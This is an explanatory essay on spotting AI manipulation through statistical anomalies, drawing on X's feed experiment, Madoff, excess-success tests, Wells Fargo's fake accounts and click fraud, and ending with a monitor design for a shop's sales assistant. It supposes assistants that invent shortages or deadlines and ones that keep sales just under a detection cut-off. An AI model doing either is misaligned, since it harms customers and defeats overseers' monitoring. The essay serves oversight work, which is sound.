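*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*. This gives a lower bound on X's performative power,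 because at least 4.7% of these users must have changed their answer. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on which party people identified with.

Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) points to a likely reason. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after it was switched off. An overseer who tests a recommender only by switching it off could therefore miss changes it has already caused.

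*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes experiments on Facebook and Instagram that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. Neither change reduced polarised attitudes, perhaps partly because the participants had already been exposed to the platforms' algorithms.

Attitudes can also change without visibly affecting engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 social media users and reported less polarisation with no loss of engagement. That change was intended and arguably beneficial, but a flag based on engagement would have missed a harmful change just as easily.

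None of this shows that a real recommender has learned to make people more predictable. Gauthier and colleagues measured attitudes and online behaviour, but to test predictability they would also have needed X's forecasts of what each user would do. X's algorithm may have shifted opinions simply because conservative posts attracted more clicks.

### Three anomalies and their innocent explanations

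A company that has its own forecasts can look for three patterns, each of which could come from steering or from something harmless.

Success may exceed the system's own forecast, for example when the app predicts that 30% of users will click on a video and 36% do. The app may have started influencing people in a way that its older training data didn't reflect, as in the first row of the football table, but a World Cup or a better catalogue could also raise clicks. The overseer should keep a copy of the old model running, because retraining will soon bring the forecasts back in line with the clicks. A holdout group, which doesn't see the recommendations, can help narrow down the cause. A World Cup would increase football viewing in both groups, while steering would increase it only among people who see the recommendations. A legitimate improvement, such as clearer video descriptions, would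 also affect only that group, so someone still has to check what changed.

Accuracy may also rise the longer people use the system. Their tastes could be narrowing, but a recommender should get better at predicting people as it learns about them. Average accuracy can also rise when less predictable users leave. Suppose the system predicts 90% of choices correctly for 500 users and 60% for another 500, an average of 75%. If 400 of the less predictable users leave, the average rises to 85%, although nobody's tastes have changed.

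To tell these explanations apart, the company could assign new users at random to the recommender or to a chronological feed for two months. It would then show both groups the same neutral selection of videos and forecast their choices from equally long histories. If the recommender's users, including those who had stopped using it, were easier to predict, the recommender would probably have changed them. Even then, they may only have found subjects they enjoy.

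Finally, forecasts may be accurate for people who use the recommender but not for a holdout group. Suppose the app forecasts that 60% of users will watch a film, and 60% of exposed users do, but only 35% of the holdout group. The forecast was accurate partly because the app influenced people to watch the film. This can have an innocent explanation, since people can't easily watch a film they have never heard of, and any useful recommendation creates such a gap. The 25-point gap measures how much influence the app had, but not whether that influence was manipulative.

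The comparison works only if the holdout group is not exposed to the influence. In Shmueli and Tafti's example, an insurer might run an ordinary A/B test by dividing drivers at random between two insurance offers. Drivers whom the app had pushed towards its forecasts would be spread evenly across both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the app's influence. The insurer would need forecasts for drivers whose notifications the app had not altered.

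## Madoff's steady returns and what too little variation shows

Results can be suspicious when they are too steady as well as when they are too high. Bernard Madoff's investment business reported returns well below the stock market's in the late 1990s, but it almost never reported a loss. The strategy he described could not have produced such steady gains. In December 2008 he confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors with other investors' money. Researchers have used similar reasoning to question sets of experiments that succeed too often. An overseer could apply it to an AI system by checking whether people with different needs accept the system's suggestions at different rates.

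### The strategy Madoff claimed to use

Madoff said he used a strategy called split-strike conversion, in which an investor buys 30 to 35 large American stocks that together track the S&P 100 share index. To limit losses, the investor also buys put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level. To help pay for the puts, the investor sells call options, which pay their buyer if the index rises above a set level. The investor therefore gives up any gains above the calls' level.

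Suppose the index stands at 525, and the investor buys puts at 520 and sells calls at 530. If the index falls to 480, the stocks lose 45 points and the puts pay back 40, leaving a loss of 5 points, or about 1%. If it rises to 560, the investor keeps only 5 of the 35 points the stocks gain. These figures ignore the price of the options. The levels come from an example in *Initial Expert Report of Amy B. Hirsch* (2026), written for the trustee liquidating Madoff's firm. The strategy reduces losses, but a fund that uses it should still lose money in most months when the index falls.

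Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to copy Madoff's product. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he told Congress that he had suspected fraud within five minutes of studying a marketing document and thought he had proved it in under four hours. In May 2000 he took his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. A copy in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001) compares Madoff's returns with those of Gateway, a real fund with a similar strategy, and with the S&P 500, a broad share index.

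| Year | Madoff | Gateway | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 14.6% | 7.4% | 10.1% |
| 1994 | 13.1% | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| 1995 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 37.6% |
| 1996 | 16.0% | 10.8% | 23.0% |
| 1997 | 16.5% | 12.0% | 33.4% |
| 1998 | 15.8% | 12.3% | 28.6% |
| 1999 | 16.7% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

Madoff beat the S&P 500 in only two of the seven years, so a check for returns far above the market's would rarely have flagged him. Gateway's yearly returns were lower than Madoff's but also fairly steady. The difference is much clearer in the monthly figures.

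### Why the returns were too smooth

Madoff reported a loss in only 3 of the 87 months that Markopolos examined, while the S&P 500 fell in 26 of them. In August 1998 the index lost 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%, even though puts can shrink a loss but can't turn it into a profit.

The pattern lasted until the scheme collapsed. Hirsch examined the accounts of Fairfield Greenwich, a firm that channelled its clients' money to Madoff. Between December 1990 and November 2008, the S&P 100 fell in 86 of 216 months, and the accounts showed a gain in 80 of those 86. The accounts had eight losing months in total, while Gateway had 56 over almost the same period. If Madoff had lost money as often as Gateway, he would have had about 56 losing months, with a standard error of about six. Eight is more than seven standard errors below that.

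Madoff's returns were also almost uncorrelated with the market that supposedly produced them. Markopolos calculated a correlation of 6% with the S&P 500 and would have accepted anything from 30% to 60% as plausible.

Madoff's average return was also too high for such a safe strategy, although it was unremarkable compared with the market's. The actuary Susan Forray made the calculation after he confessed, in *The Rat Without a Tail* (2009). The S&P 100 had gained an average of 0.85% a month. Using a standard option-pricing formula, she estimated that options strong enough to remove nearly all of the losses would have cost about 0.5% a month. That would have left 0.35%, but Madoff's investors were told they had earned 0.90% after fees.

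Markopolos could also check whether the trades were possible. Madoff claimed to sell calls covering the full value of his stocks, which Markopolos put at between $3 billion and more than $7 billion. All the S&P 100 calls outstanding on the Chicago exchange in early May 2000 covered only $7.9 billion. Madoff would have sold at least a third of them, and other traders would have noticed.

These calculations ruled out the strategy Madoff described, but they didn't show where the returns came from. Markopolos considered two explanations, a Ponzi scheme and front-running, in which Madoff would have used his brokerage's knowledge of customers' orders to buy shares just before they did. Both are illegal, but front-running would have produced real profits. In 2000 and 2001, he could not tell which it was. Steady returns are normal for some investments, such as US Treasury bills, but Madoff's were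 suspicious because he said they came from stocks.

A routine search for smooth returns might have flagged Madoff. RiskData (2009), a company that sells risk analysis, calculated the bias ratio, which compares how many small gains and small losses a fund reports. For Fairfield Sentry, a Fairfield Greenwich fund invested with Madoff, the ratio had been between 6 and 7 since August 2005, so small gains greatly outnumbered small losses. RiskData also found that the fund's risk profile did not fit its stated style or its peer group. But RiskData published this analysis after Madoff's confession, when it was easy to pick a measure that would have worked. Funds that own rarely traded assets can also report smooth returns honestly, because nobody knows the assets' exact value from month to month.

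### Why the SEC did not act

The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, investigated the failure and published a report in 2009, which he summarised in testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff, including several versions of Markopolos's analysis. It carried out three examinations and two investigations but never checked Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

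The SEC came close to uncovering the fraud several times. One team drafted a letter asking for trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, but did not send it because the reply would take too long to review. Kotz noted that the reply would have contained very little data, since Madoff wasn't trading. During another examination, an assistant director asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades, and learned that Madoff's account there had shown no activity during the period. The assistant director did not follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply. Investigators later learned that Madoff had held no options on a particular date, and again did not pursue it.

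Kotz gave several reasons. Many staff couldn't believe that someone of Madoff's standing was running a Ponzi scheme. Supervisors limited the examinations to front-running, sent inexperienced people and wanted them to move on to the next case. Staff also accepted Madoff's implausible answers. In 2006 he attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*.

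SEC staff were much more sceptical of Markopolos. In a November 2005 email, *RE: Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting*, the examiner Peter Lamore wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money and was "on a fishing expedition". This was a poor reason to dismiss him, because the SEC's reward covered front-running, which Markopolos considered unlikely, but not the Ponzi scheme he thought much more probable. However, Forray notes that some of his evidence was hearsay, that he had insisted on anonymity, and that he often argued Madoff must be cheating because he couldn't match the returns himself. She thinks a simple chart of the monthly returns might have persuaded the SEC.

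The failed examinations also helped Madoff, who cited them to reassure hesitant investors. An overseer who investigates an AI system superficially and finds nothing could do similar harm, because the company can then say the system has been cleared.

### Experiments that succeed too often

A study's statistical power is its probability of finding an effect that really exists. If five independent studies each have 50% power, the probability that all five succeed is

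0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

A researcher who ran five such studies should expect two or three successes. A paper that reports five out of five therefore looks suspicious, even if the effect is real.

Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) turned this idea into a test that compares the number of significant results with the number expected from the studies' statistical power. They found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, but they called the test exploratory and urged caution. In *Significance-chasing bias*, they list unpublished failures, analyses chosen for their significant results, and fabricated data as possible causes of an excess.

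The psychologist Greg Francis applied the test to individual papers. In *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* (2013), he recalls using it on Daryl Bem's experiments, which seemed to show that people can sense the future. He later examined articles with four or more experiments that the journal *Psychological Science* published between 2009 and 2012, and concluded that readers should not trust 82% of them.

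Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that nobody needs a statistical test to reveal publication bias, according to Replication Index's *DataColada* (2025). Suppose that 95% of papers leave out some failed studies, and that a test is 12 times as likely to flag those papers as the others. A flag then raises the probability that a paper left out failed studies from 95% to 99.6%, which hardly changes how anyone should read the paper. This objection matters less for AI systems if few of them manipulate people, because an overseer would then learn much more from an equally accurate flag.

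The test can also wrongly suggest bias if it underestimates the studies' power, as Replication Index notes. With 80% power instead of 50%, five successes out of five would happen 33% of the time. The result also depends on which experiments and tests the critic includes. Van Boxtel and Koch (2016), in *Reevaluating excess success in psychological science*, argue that Francis flagged one of their papers by including the wrong experiments and tests. An overseer can make the same mistakes by choosing the wrong base rate or dividing customers into the wrong groups.

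Uri Simonsohn, one of Data Colada's writers, complained in *It Does Not Follow* (2012) that Francis had cherry-picked the papers he criticised. Anyone who tests many papers and publishes only the alarming results creates a selection problem of their own. An overseer who checks many systems for unusually even results should therefore report how many there were.

### When everyone accepts at the same rate

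Suppose the kettle shop's assistant offers customers a five-year warranty. The overseer sorts them into 20 groups of 500, according to the price of what they bought and whether they already have insurance. Overall, 30% accept. If every customer had the same 30% chance of accepting, each group's rate would have a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70/500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. The spread between groups, measured as the standard deviation of their 20 rates, would also be about 2 points. The lowest group would typically be near 26% and the highest near 34%.

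But these customers should differ in how likely they are to accept. Someone with a £200 machine and no insurance has more reason to buy a warranty than someone with a £15 kettle and a policy that covers it. If the groups' true acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, random variation raises the expected spread to √(5² + 2.05²), or about 5.4 points.

| Spread between groups | What it suggests |
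|---|---|
| About 5 points | Acceptance depends on something that differs between the groups, possibly need |
| About 2 points | Need, as measured by these groups, no longer predicts acceptance |
| About 1 point | Something is making the results more even than independent choices would |

We would expect a spread as small as 2 points if the assistant pressured everyone so effectively that their circumstances no longer affected whether they complied.

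A spread of 1 point is stranger, because 20 groups of people choosing independently would produce a spread that small less than once in 2,000 tries. Manipulation alone would not explain it, since manipulated people's choices still vary by chance. The assistant may have stopped offering the warranty once each group reached 150 sales, or someone may have made up the figures, as Madoff did. The overseer should compare the assistant's records with the payment processor's, which is the kind of independent check the SEC never completed.

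The test needs large groups. Chance alone would usually produce a spread of 1.4 to 2.7 points here, so the true rates could still differ slightly even if the result is 2 points. With only 50 customers in each group, chance would produce a spread of about 6.5 points, and the overseer would probably miss even the 5-point differences.

### Innocent reasons for even results

Acceptance rates may be similar across groups because the customers in each group are alike. If the overseer had grouped customers by birthday, for example, every group would have about the same needs and should accept at about the same rate. The product may also be something everybody needs, such as a plug adapter for a kettle sold with a foreign plug. A default option can also level the rates, because many people leave a box ticked whatever their needs. Such a default may be harmless, but it can also be the method of manipulation,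 as Amazon's preselected Prime trial shows.

Good advice can also produce even results. An assistant that offers each group a different warranty, suited to its products and budget, might sell equally well to all of them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models were also more persuasive than humans with both hostile and favourable listeners, so success with many kinds of people is weak evidence of manipulation.

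A normal spread in acceptance rates doesn't rule out manipulation by an assistant either. If a false deadline raises every group's rate by 10 percentage points, the spread stays the same. A chatbot that targets a few vulnerable users, like those that Williams and colleagues trained, may widen the spread.

To separate these explanations, the overseer can check whether, in the same groups, customers who needed the same offer more were also more likely to accept it before the latest update. If customers with insurance used to accept at 15% and those without it at 45%, and both now accept at 30%, the assistant has probably changed how people decide. As with the subscription offers, the overseer could also vary the price at random and see whether acceptance falls as the price rises. Reviewers would then read the conversations with insured customers to see what reasons the assistant gave them for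 paying twice.

This reasoning is extended to AI influence from finance and science, since neither Madoff's returns nor the tests of published experiments involved an AI persuading anyone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) comes closer, but it compared manipulative tactics rather than people with different needs. Participants went along with flattery 77.0% of the time and with biased descriptions of brands 29.3% of the time, so manipulation by AI does not always produce even results. People who trusted AI more were also somewhat more likely to comply (a correlation of 0.22). If the same were true at the kettle shop, acceptance could vary widely between groups because of differences in trust, even if need made no difference. The overseer should therefore check which customers accept as well as how much the rates vary.

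## Outlier thresholds at Wells Fargo and in advertising fraud

Many organisations look for misconduct by comparing people with their peers and investigating the outliers. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, did this with its branch staff. According to its regulator, the bank's cut-off flagged about four people a month for nine months, while some 30,000 showed signs of the same misconduct. Advertisers looking for fake clicks can also miss fraud, because fraudsters can make their numbers look average. But investigators can often prove that an account or a click is fake, and it is much harder to prove that an AI system manipulated someone into agreeing.

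### Sales goals and accounts nobody asked for

Wells Fargo wanted to sell every customer at least eight products, such as current accounts, savings accounts and cards. It raised its branches' sales goals every year from 2002 until 2013. Managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the bank's regions to meet them, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the board's independent directors published. Staff who fell short could lose their jobs, and many opened accounts or ordered cards without asking the customer. The consultancy PwC later identified about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016.

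Most of what is known about the monitoring comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* set out allegations against five executives in January 2020. The *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) ruled against one of them, Claudia Russ Anderson, the senior risk officer for the branches. She appealed, and the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) set that decision aside in October. The order is not a ruling on the merits, and she admitted nothing and paid no fine, as Banking Dive reported, so the decision's findings are best read as the regulator's side of the case.

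Unusual success did point to the problem in Arizona, which rose from last to first in the bank's regional sales rankings within two years of getting a new leader in 2007. Senior managers treated the region as a model and sent other regional leaders to study it. Consultants working for Wells Fargo's directors later found that Arizona had the third-highest number of suspicious accounts per employee of any region. Witnesses said its leader had also used some good management techniques, so misconduct may explain only part of the rise.

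The bank's headline figure was much less informative, because millions of doubtful accounts can have little effect on an average over a whole bank. At the end of 2013, the bank reported 6.16 products per household, and the industry regarded it as "the king of cross-sell". When the consultants removed every account and credit card that PwC had identified as unfunded or suspicious, the figure never changed by more than 0.04 in any quarter.

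A better sign was the funding rate, the share of new current and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. An unfunded account isn't necessarily unauthorised. One manager wrote of the "bread-maker effect", in which a customer means to use a product but never does. The same manager also said that some products should never have been sold, and admitted that it would be hard to tell the two causes apart.

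### Who the monitoring caught

Wells Fargo staff had an incentive to make accounts look funded, because the funding rate affected their pay and whether a sale counted. Some moved a customer's money into a new account and then moved it back, which the bank called "simulated funding". From 2013, a team in the branch division searched for accounts where the money was moved out within a day and there was no other activity. The OCC decision records three versions of the cut-off.

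| Period | Staff flagged for simulated funding | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Those with at least 50 suspicious accounts in five months, or with at least ten a month in four of the five months, if these made up 10% of their sales | 38 in November |
| December 2013 to July 2014 | None, because the bank paused the search | 0 |
| July 2014 to March 2015 | The top 0.01% | About 4 a month |
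| April 2015 to September 2016 | The top 0.05% | About 18 a month |

Under the 2013 rule, a banker could fake nine accounts every month without meeting either condition. The pause followed articles in the Los Angeles Times about the first dismissals. The OCC alleges that the bank paused to limit how many people it would have to fire, and later kept the cut-offs high for the same reason.

The search flagged about 700 people in total. The OCC estimated that they had opened 24,500, or about 2.4%, of the roughly one million accounts with suspected simulated funding between 2013 and 2016. The true share could be considerably higher, because the estimate counts only one month's accounts for each person. The one million figure is also uncertain. PwC included any account that it could not rule out, and Russ Anderson argued that this produced many false positives. The OCC, however, thought that PwC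 had probably missed some unauthorised accounts.

Complaints from staff and customers went through different cut-offs. If someone accused a banker of opening an account without consent, the team first checked what share of the banker's new accounts lacked a customer's signature. If the share was below 15% and no customers had complained, it closed the case. If the share was between 15% and 40%, it emailed the banker's managers to recommend training. It telephoned customers only if more than 40% of the accounts, or more than 100 accounts, lacked signatures. It spoke to at most five customers, and generally needed three to confirm the allegation before it referred the case to investigators.

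This last step would miss most moderate offenders. If a banker had opened one in five accounts without consent, and all five customers answered and knew what had happened, the probability of at least three confirmations would be

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 6%.

Even a banker who had faked half the accounts would escape half the time. In 2014 the team referred 693 of 10,964 allegations, also about 6%, though some of the others were presumably unfounded and the most serious had gone straight to investigators.

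### When misconduct becomes the base rate

A cut-off at the top 0.01% selects a fixed share of people, regardless of what they have done. If every banker at Wells Fargo had faked twice as many accounts, or half as many, the rule would have flagged about the same number of people. When the bank moved the cut-off to 0.05%, it flagged more than four times as many people, an increase that could have happened without any change in their behaviour.

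A cut-off measured in standard deviations from the average has a different weakness. Suppose an overseer compares each of many sales assistants like the kettle shop's with all the others. The honest ones sell in 10% of conversations on average and the manipulative ones in 15%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point within each group.

| Share of assistants that are manipulative | Average of all assistants | Standard deviation of all assistants | Typical manipulative assistant's distance above average |
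|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.05% | 1.1 points | 4.4 standard deviations |
| 5% | 10.25% | 1.5 points | 3.2 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 1.8 points | 2.5 |
| 30% | 11.5% | 2.5 points | 1.4 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 2.7 points | 0.9 |

The manipulative assistants raise the average success rate and, more importantly, widen the spread. So a flag at three standard deviations catches most of them when they make up 1% of the total, but almost none when they make up 30%. The median is harder to distort and would still be only about 10.6% with 30% manipulative assistants, but it too stops being a useful baseline once they are the majority.

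Wells Fargo may have been near the lower rows of this table. The OCC alleges that about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding. The branch division's leaders equated 1,000 to 2,000 people with 1% to 2% of staff, so that would be about 30% of the division. Some of those signs must have had innocent causes, such as a customer trying an account and changing their mind. Even so, a banker whose figures looked typical for the division could have been faking accounts regularly.

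AI systems could make this problem worse because a thousand shops may all use the same model, whereas thousands of bankers each decided separately whether to cheat. If an update causes that model to invent shortages, every shop's assistant changes at once, and each still looks normal compared with the others.

### Finding a cleaner comparison

An overseer can avoid a contaminated base rate by using a comparison that the misconduct hasn't affected. In September 2012 Florida's funding rate was about 71%, only six points below the bank's average of 77%. But it was 19 points below the bank's 2005 average, and 24 points below the 95% that the bank had passed by 2016, when it had lowered its goals and was watching sales practices more closely. Even 2005 wasn't a clean period, since an internal memo had already projected 680 cases of staff manipulating sales figures in 2004, up from 63 in 2000.

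Investigating the worst cases first is reasonable when investigators are few, but it is a mistake to assume that everyone below the cut-off is honest. Wells Fargo could have checked this by investigating 100 people chosen at random from the 30,000. If 60 of them had faked accounts, the bank could have estimated that about 18,000 of the 30,000 had done so, give or take 3,000. It would have learned much more about the scale of the problem from those 100 people than from the four most extreme cases each month.

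About 1% of branch staff lost their jobs each year for sales misconduct, and Wells Fargo's directors found that the chief executive and other senior managers thought this showed that nearly everyone else behaved well. The executive who supervised the sales goals called the figure "mind boggling to me it's so low". But the 1% included only people the bank had caught. In May 2015, according to the OCC, managers told the board's risk committee that only a small percentage of staff had engaged in "outlier behavior". They did not explain that "outlier" meant the top 0.01% or 0.05%, a definition that guaranteed a small percentage.

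Russ Anderson argued that her controls had reduced misconduct. The directors' consultants did find that suspected simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013 to July 2015, but the bank was also lowering its sales goals during that time, so the decline doesn't show that the monitoring worked. The OCC also pointed to complaints and reports from staff that were rising again in 2015.

### How false sales raised the next target

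Accounts that customers had not wanted also inflated Wells Fargo's sales goals, because the bank set each year's goal by adding a percentage to the previous year's sales. Regional leaders called the unwanted accounts "junk" and warned that they would have to sell even more of them to reach the next goal.

In a hypothetical example, a region sells 100 products, five of them fake. The bank sets the next year's goal 10% higher, at 110, but genuine sales grow by only 4%, from 95 to about 99. Staff must fake 11 sales to reach the goal. If the bank had excluded the five fakes from its calculation, the goal would have been 104.5 and the gap about six. The goal would still have been unrealistic, but counting the fakes nearly doubled the shortfall.

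A company that trains a sales assistant could repeat this mistake by accepting each new version only if it outsells the previous one. Any sales made through deception would then raise the sales figure that the next version must beat, and an honest version might be rejected because it sells less.

### Staff who learned to pass the checks

Staff used simulated funding to get round a quality check. The funding rate was supposed to distinguish accounts that customers wanted from those they did not, and it did so until staff began funding the accounts themselves. One service manager admitted doing this because a new account needed $100 before the banker got credit for the sale.

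The bank also surveyed customers by telephone, and some staff entered false numbers for customers who might give a poor score. One branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. In Arizona, the regional leader told a district manager to aim for a funding rate above the bank's 87.5% guideline, but warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Though not fraudulent, this advice turned the minimum standard into a target.

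From 2009, the funding rate in Los Angeles was consistently better than Wells Fargo's average, yet the bank's directors reported that Los Angeles and neighbouring Orange County had the most suspected simulated funding per employee. To test whether the fakes explained the better rate, consultants removed the suspicious accounts, and the pattern remained. Los Angeles seems to have had more funded accounts than average for other reasons, so its overall rate was a poor guide to cheating by individual staff.

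### Clicks without customers

People have also gamed the numbers in online advertising, where advertisers often pay a website or app each time somebody clicks on an ad or installs the product it promotes. The industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for views, clicks and installs that do not come from interested people, including accidental taps as well as fraud. The Media Rating Council, an American body that sets standards for measuring audiences, separates general invalid traffic, which routine filters such as lists of known bots can catch, from sophisticated invalid traffic, which takes closer analysis to find.

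Consider a shop that advertises its app inside other apps and pays for clicks or installs. The table shows what it might see from five sources. (The numbers are invented, but each trick is a familiar one.)

| Source | Views that lead to a click | Clicks that lead to an install | Time from click to install | Installers still active after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested people | 1% | 5% | Mostly minutes | 25% |
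| Bots that only click | 10% | 0% | – | – |
| Fake clicks in the names of many real people, some of whom later install the app anyway | 10% | 0.05% | Spread over days | 25% |
| A fake click sent while a real person is already installing the app | 1% | 60% | Seconds | 25% |
| Bots that click and install | 1% | 5% | Mostly minutes | 0% |

A high click rate alone is weak evidence of fraud, since a good ad in a good position also gets many clicks. But some of the people who click out of interest should go on to install the advertised app. If 5% of them normally do, the probability that 100 clicks lead to no installs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A high click rate with no later activity is therefore strong evidence that the clicks did not come from interested people.

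It is weaker evidence of fraud, because the ad may sit so close to a button that people keep hitting the ad by mistake, or the link to the app may be broken. The advertiser can test the link and look at where the ad appears before accusing anyone.

Later activity can't be the only check, because in the third and fourth rows real people install the app and use it as much as anyone else. The fraudster falsely claims credit for these installs, and only the conversion rate or the timing reveals this. As with a sales assistant, a holdout group would help. The advertiser could withhold its ads from some people at random and see whether fewer of them install the app.

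### Fraud that stays close to the average

Researchers can sometimes detect fake clicks without comparing people with one another. *The Dark Side(-Channel) of Mobile Devices* (2017), a survey of research on network traffic, describes a tool called MAdFraud that ran Android apps on simulated phones. Since nobody was touching the phones, any click on an ad had to be fake. The tool found that 27 apps generated clicks and that 30% of apps requested ads while running in the background, where no one could see them. It could not examine encrypted traffic, so it may have missed other apps that did the same.

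Some fraudsters get round this by waiting for a real person. *Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild* (2021) describes an app that shows an ad and does nothing suspicious until the user clicks on it. The app then randomly decides whether to send a second, fake click, and when and where on the screen to place it. The fake clicks follow each user's own habits, so their timing and position look human, and methods that search for differences between fake and normal patterns fail. A simulated phone that nobody touches would never trigger the fake clicks. If an advertiser queries the extra clicks, the fraudster can say that interested people sometimes click twice.

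Staying close to the average limits how much a fraudster can take. If an app gets 1,000 real clicks, which lead to 50 installs, and adds 200 fake clicks, its conversion rate drops from 5% to about 4.2%. An advertiser would need roughly 10,000 clicks on each of two apps to detect a gap that small reliably, and honest apps may well differ by more. But the advertiser pays for only 20% more clicks than it should, whereas the app could have used bots to bill it for ten times as many. A threshold that never catches anyone may still be useful if it makes people cheat less. How much it helps depends on how many people cheat, and at Wells Fargo a few fake accounts a month from each of thousands of bankers would have added up quickly.

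Advertisers can also lose their fraud-free baseline. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) is the first systematic study of a kind of fraud that begins in ad networks' own software, which developers build into their apps. It concerns splash ads, which fill the screen when an app opens. If a network's software inflates clicks in every app that uses it, the inflated rate will look normal when those apps are compared with one another. To detect the fraud, the advertiser would have to compare them with apps on a different network or test the software directly.

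An AI system could end up with an average-looking success rate without anyone planning it. If a company rewards an assistant for sales but rejects any version that sells more than 14% of the time, the remaining versions will sell just under 14%. Some may be honest, while others manipulate a few customers and do an ordinary job with the rest. Keeping the cut-off secret would not prevent this, because repeated rejection alone selects for assistants that stay below it.

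### A false account is easier to prove than a false yes

Wells Fargo's investigators set up a few accounts for invented customers. Within 24 hours, two employees found the accounts, ordered debit cards for them, and recorded in the bank's system that they had spoken to the customers. The OCC quotes the head of investigations describing this in a 2013 email. Like MAdFraud's evidence, his was conclusive because no customer existed who could have agreed.

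Investigators can also use these known fakes to test a detector. They can mix the fake clicks with clicks they have watched people make. Because they know which clicks are fake, they can count how many the detector catches and how many real clicks it wrongly flags. The result applies only to the methods of faking clicks that they included.

If the kettle shop's assistant invents a shortage, the manipulated customer is still a real person who chose to buy and paid with their own card. They will probably use the kettle, so they may not show the inactivity that exposes bots and unwanted accounts. Testers can pose as customers to find out whether the assistant lies about stock, but this won't show which real customers bought because of the lie. Comparing randomly assigned groups of customers can show roughly how many did, but usually not which ones.

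Wells Fargo's staff did something closer to this when they told customers that certain products came only as a package, which the bank called "bundling". These customers agreed to everything they received, but because of a lie. PwC's count of about 1.9 million unauthorised accounts from 2013 to 2016 excludes bundling, according to the OCC decision. Account data can show that money went into an account and straight out again, but not what a banker told the customer. The kettle shop at least has a transcript of what its assistant said, which it can compare with the number of kettles in the warehouse.

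## A worked monitor for a sales assistant

An overseer can combine several checks from the earlier cases into one monitor for a shop's AI assistant. No one appears to have published a test of whether a success-rate flag catches manipulation by an AI system that real customers use. The design below is therefore an illustration, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

The nearest real example is a trial reported in *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) and run by a company that sells such an assistant. Between May and September 2026, the company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to get no assistant, its own assistant Javo, an assistant built on GPT-5.2 or, on some sites, a chat with human sales staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no assistant. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without an assistant, and complaints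 did not rise. Auditors who did not know which seller had written each message found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 assistant's.

The trial used most of the checks that a monitor needs, but it did not include a deliberately manipulative assistant, so it can't show whether those checks would have caught one. Tannenbaum also runs the company and reports no independent review of the statistics. Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 assistant, which is hard to believe when Tannenbaum had expected 1% to 4%. Together with the 10.0% gain, this would mean that the GPT-5.2 assistant cut revenue by about 6% compared with having no assistant, although only 8% of visitors wrote to it.

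### Forecasting the expected rate

The monitor starts with a forecast of how many conversations should end in a sale. To make it, the shop takes past conversations from comparable AI assistants that reviewers have already checked for honesty, and groups them by product, price and what the shop knew about the customer before each conversation.

| Customer on arrival | Share of conversations | Expected sales rate | Contribution to the total |
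|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for a particular kettle | 30% | 24% | 7.2 points |
| Browsing kettles under £40 | 40% | 9% | 3.6 points |
| Browsing kettles over £40 | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points |
| All customers | 100% | | 12.0% |

If an advertising campaign changes the three shares to 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected rate rises to 15.5%. An overseer who still expected 12% would attribute the increase to the assistant.

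The forecast should not use anything that customers write during the conversation. Suppose the assistant convinces customers that they urgently need a kettle, and they say so. If the forecast uses that urgency as a fact about them, it will be higher for these customers, and the comparison will not show the effect of the manipulation. The shop should also avoid retraining the forecast during the test, as it should with a recommender's forecasts.

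### Measuring lift with a holdout group

The shop hides the assistant from a randomly chosen fifth of its visitors. It has to compare all the visitors in both groups, including those who never open a chat, because people who open one are usually keener to buy.

Suppose 100,000 visitors can see the assistant and 3.8% of them buy something, compared with 3.0% of 25,000 visitors in the holdout group. The lift is 0.8 percentage points. If 8% of visitors open the chat and the assistant affects nobody else, the lift among those who open it is 0.8/0.08, or 10 points. Even with this many visitors, the margin of error on that 10-point estimate is about 3 points either way. If 18% of conversations end in a sale, about 8% of chat users would have bought something without the assistant.

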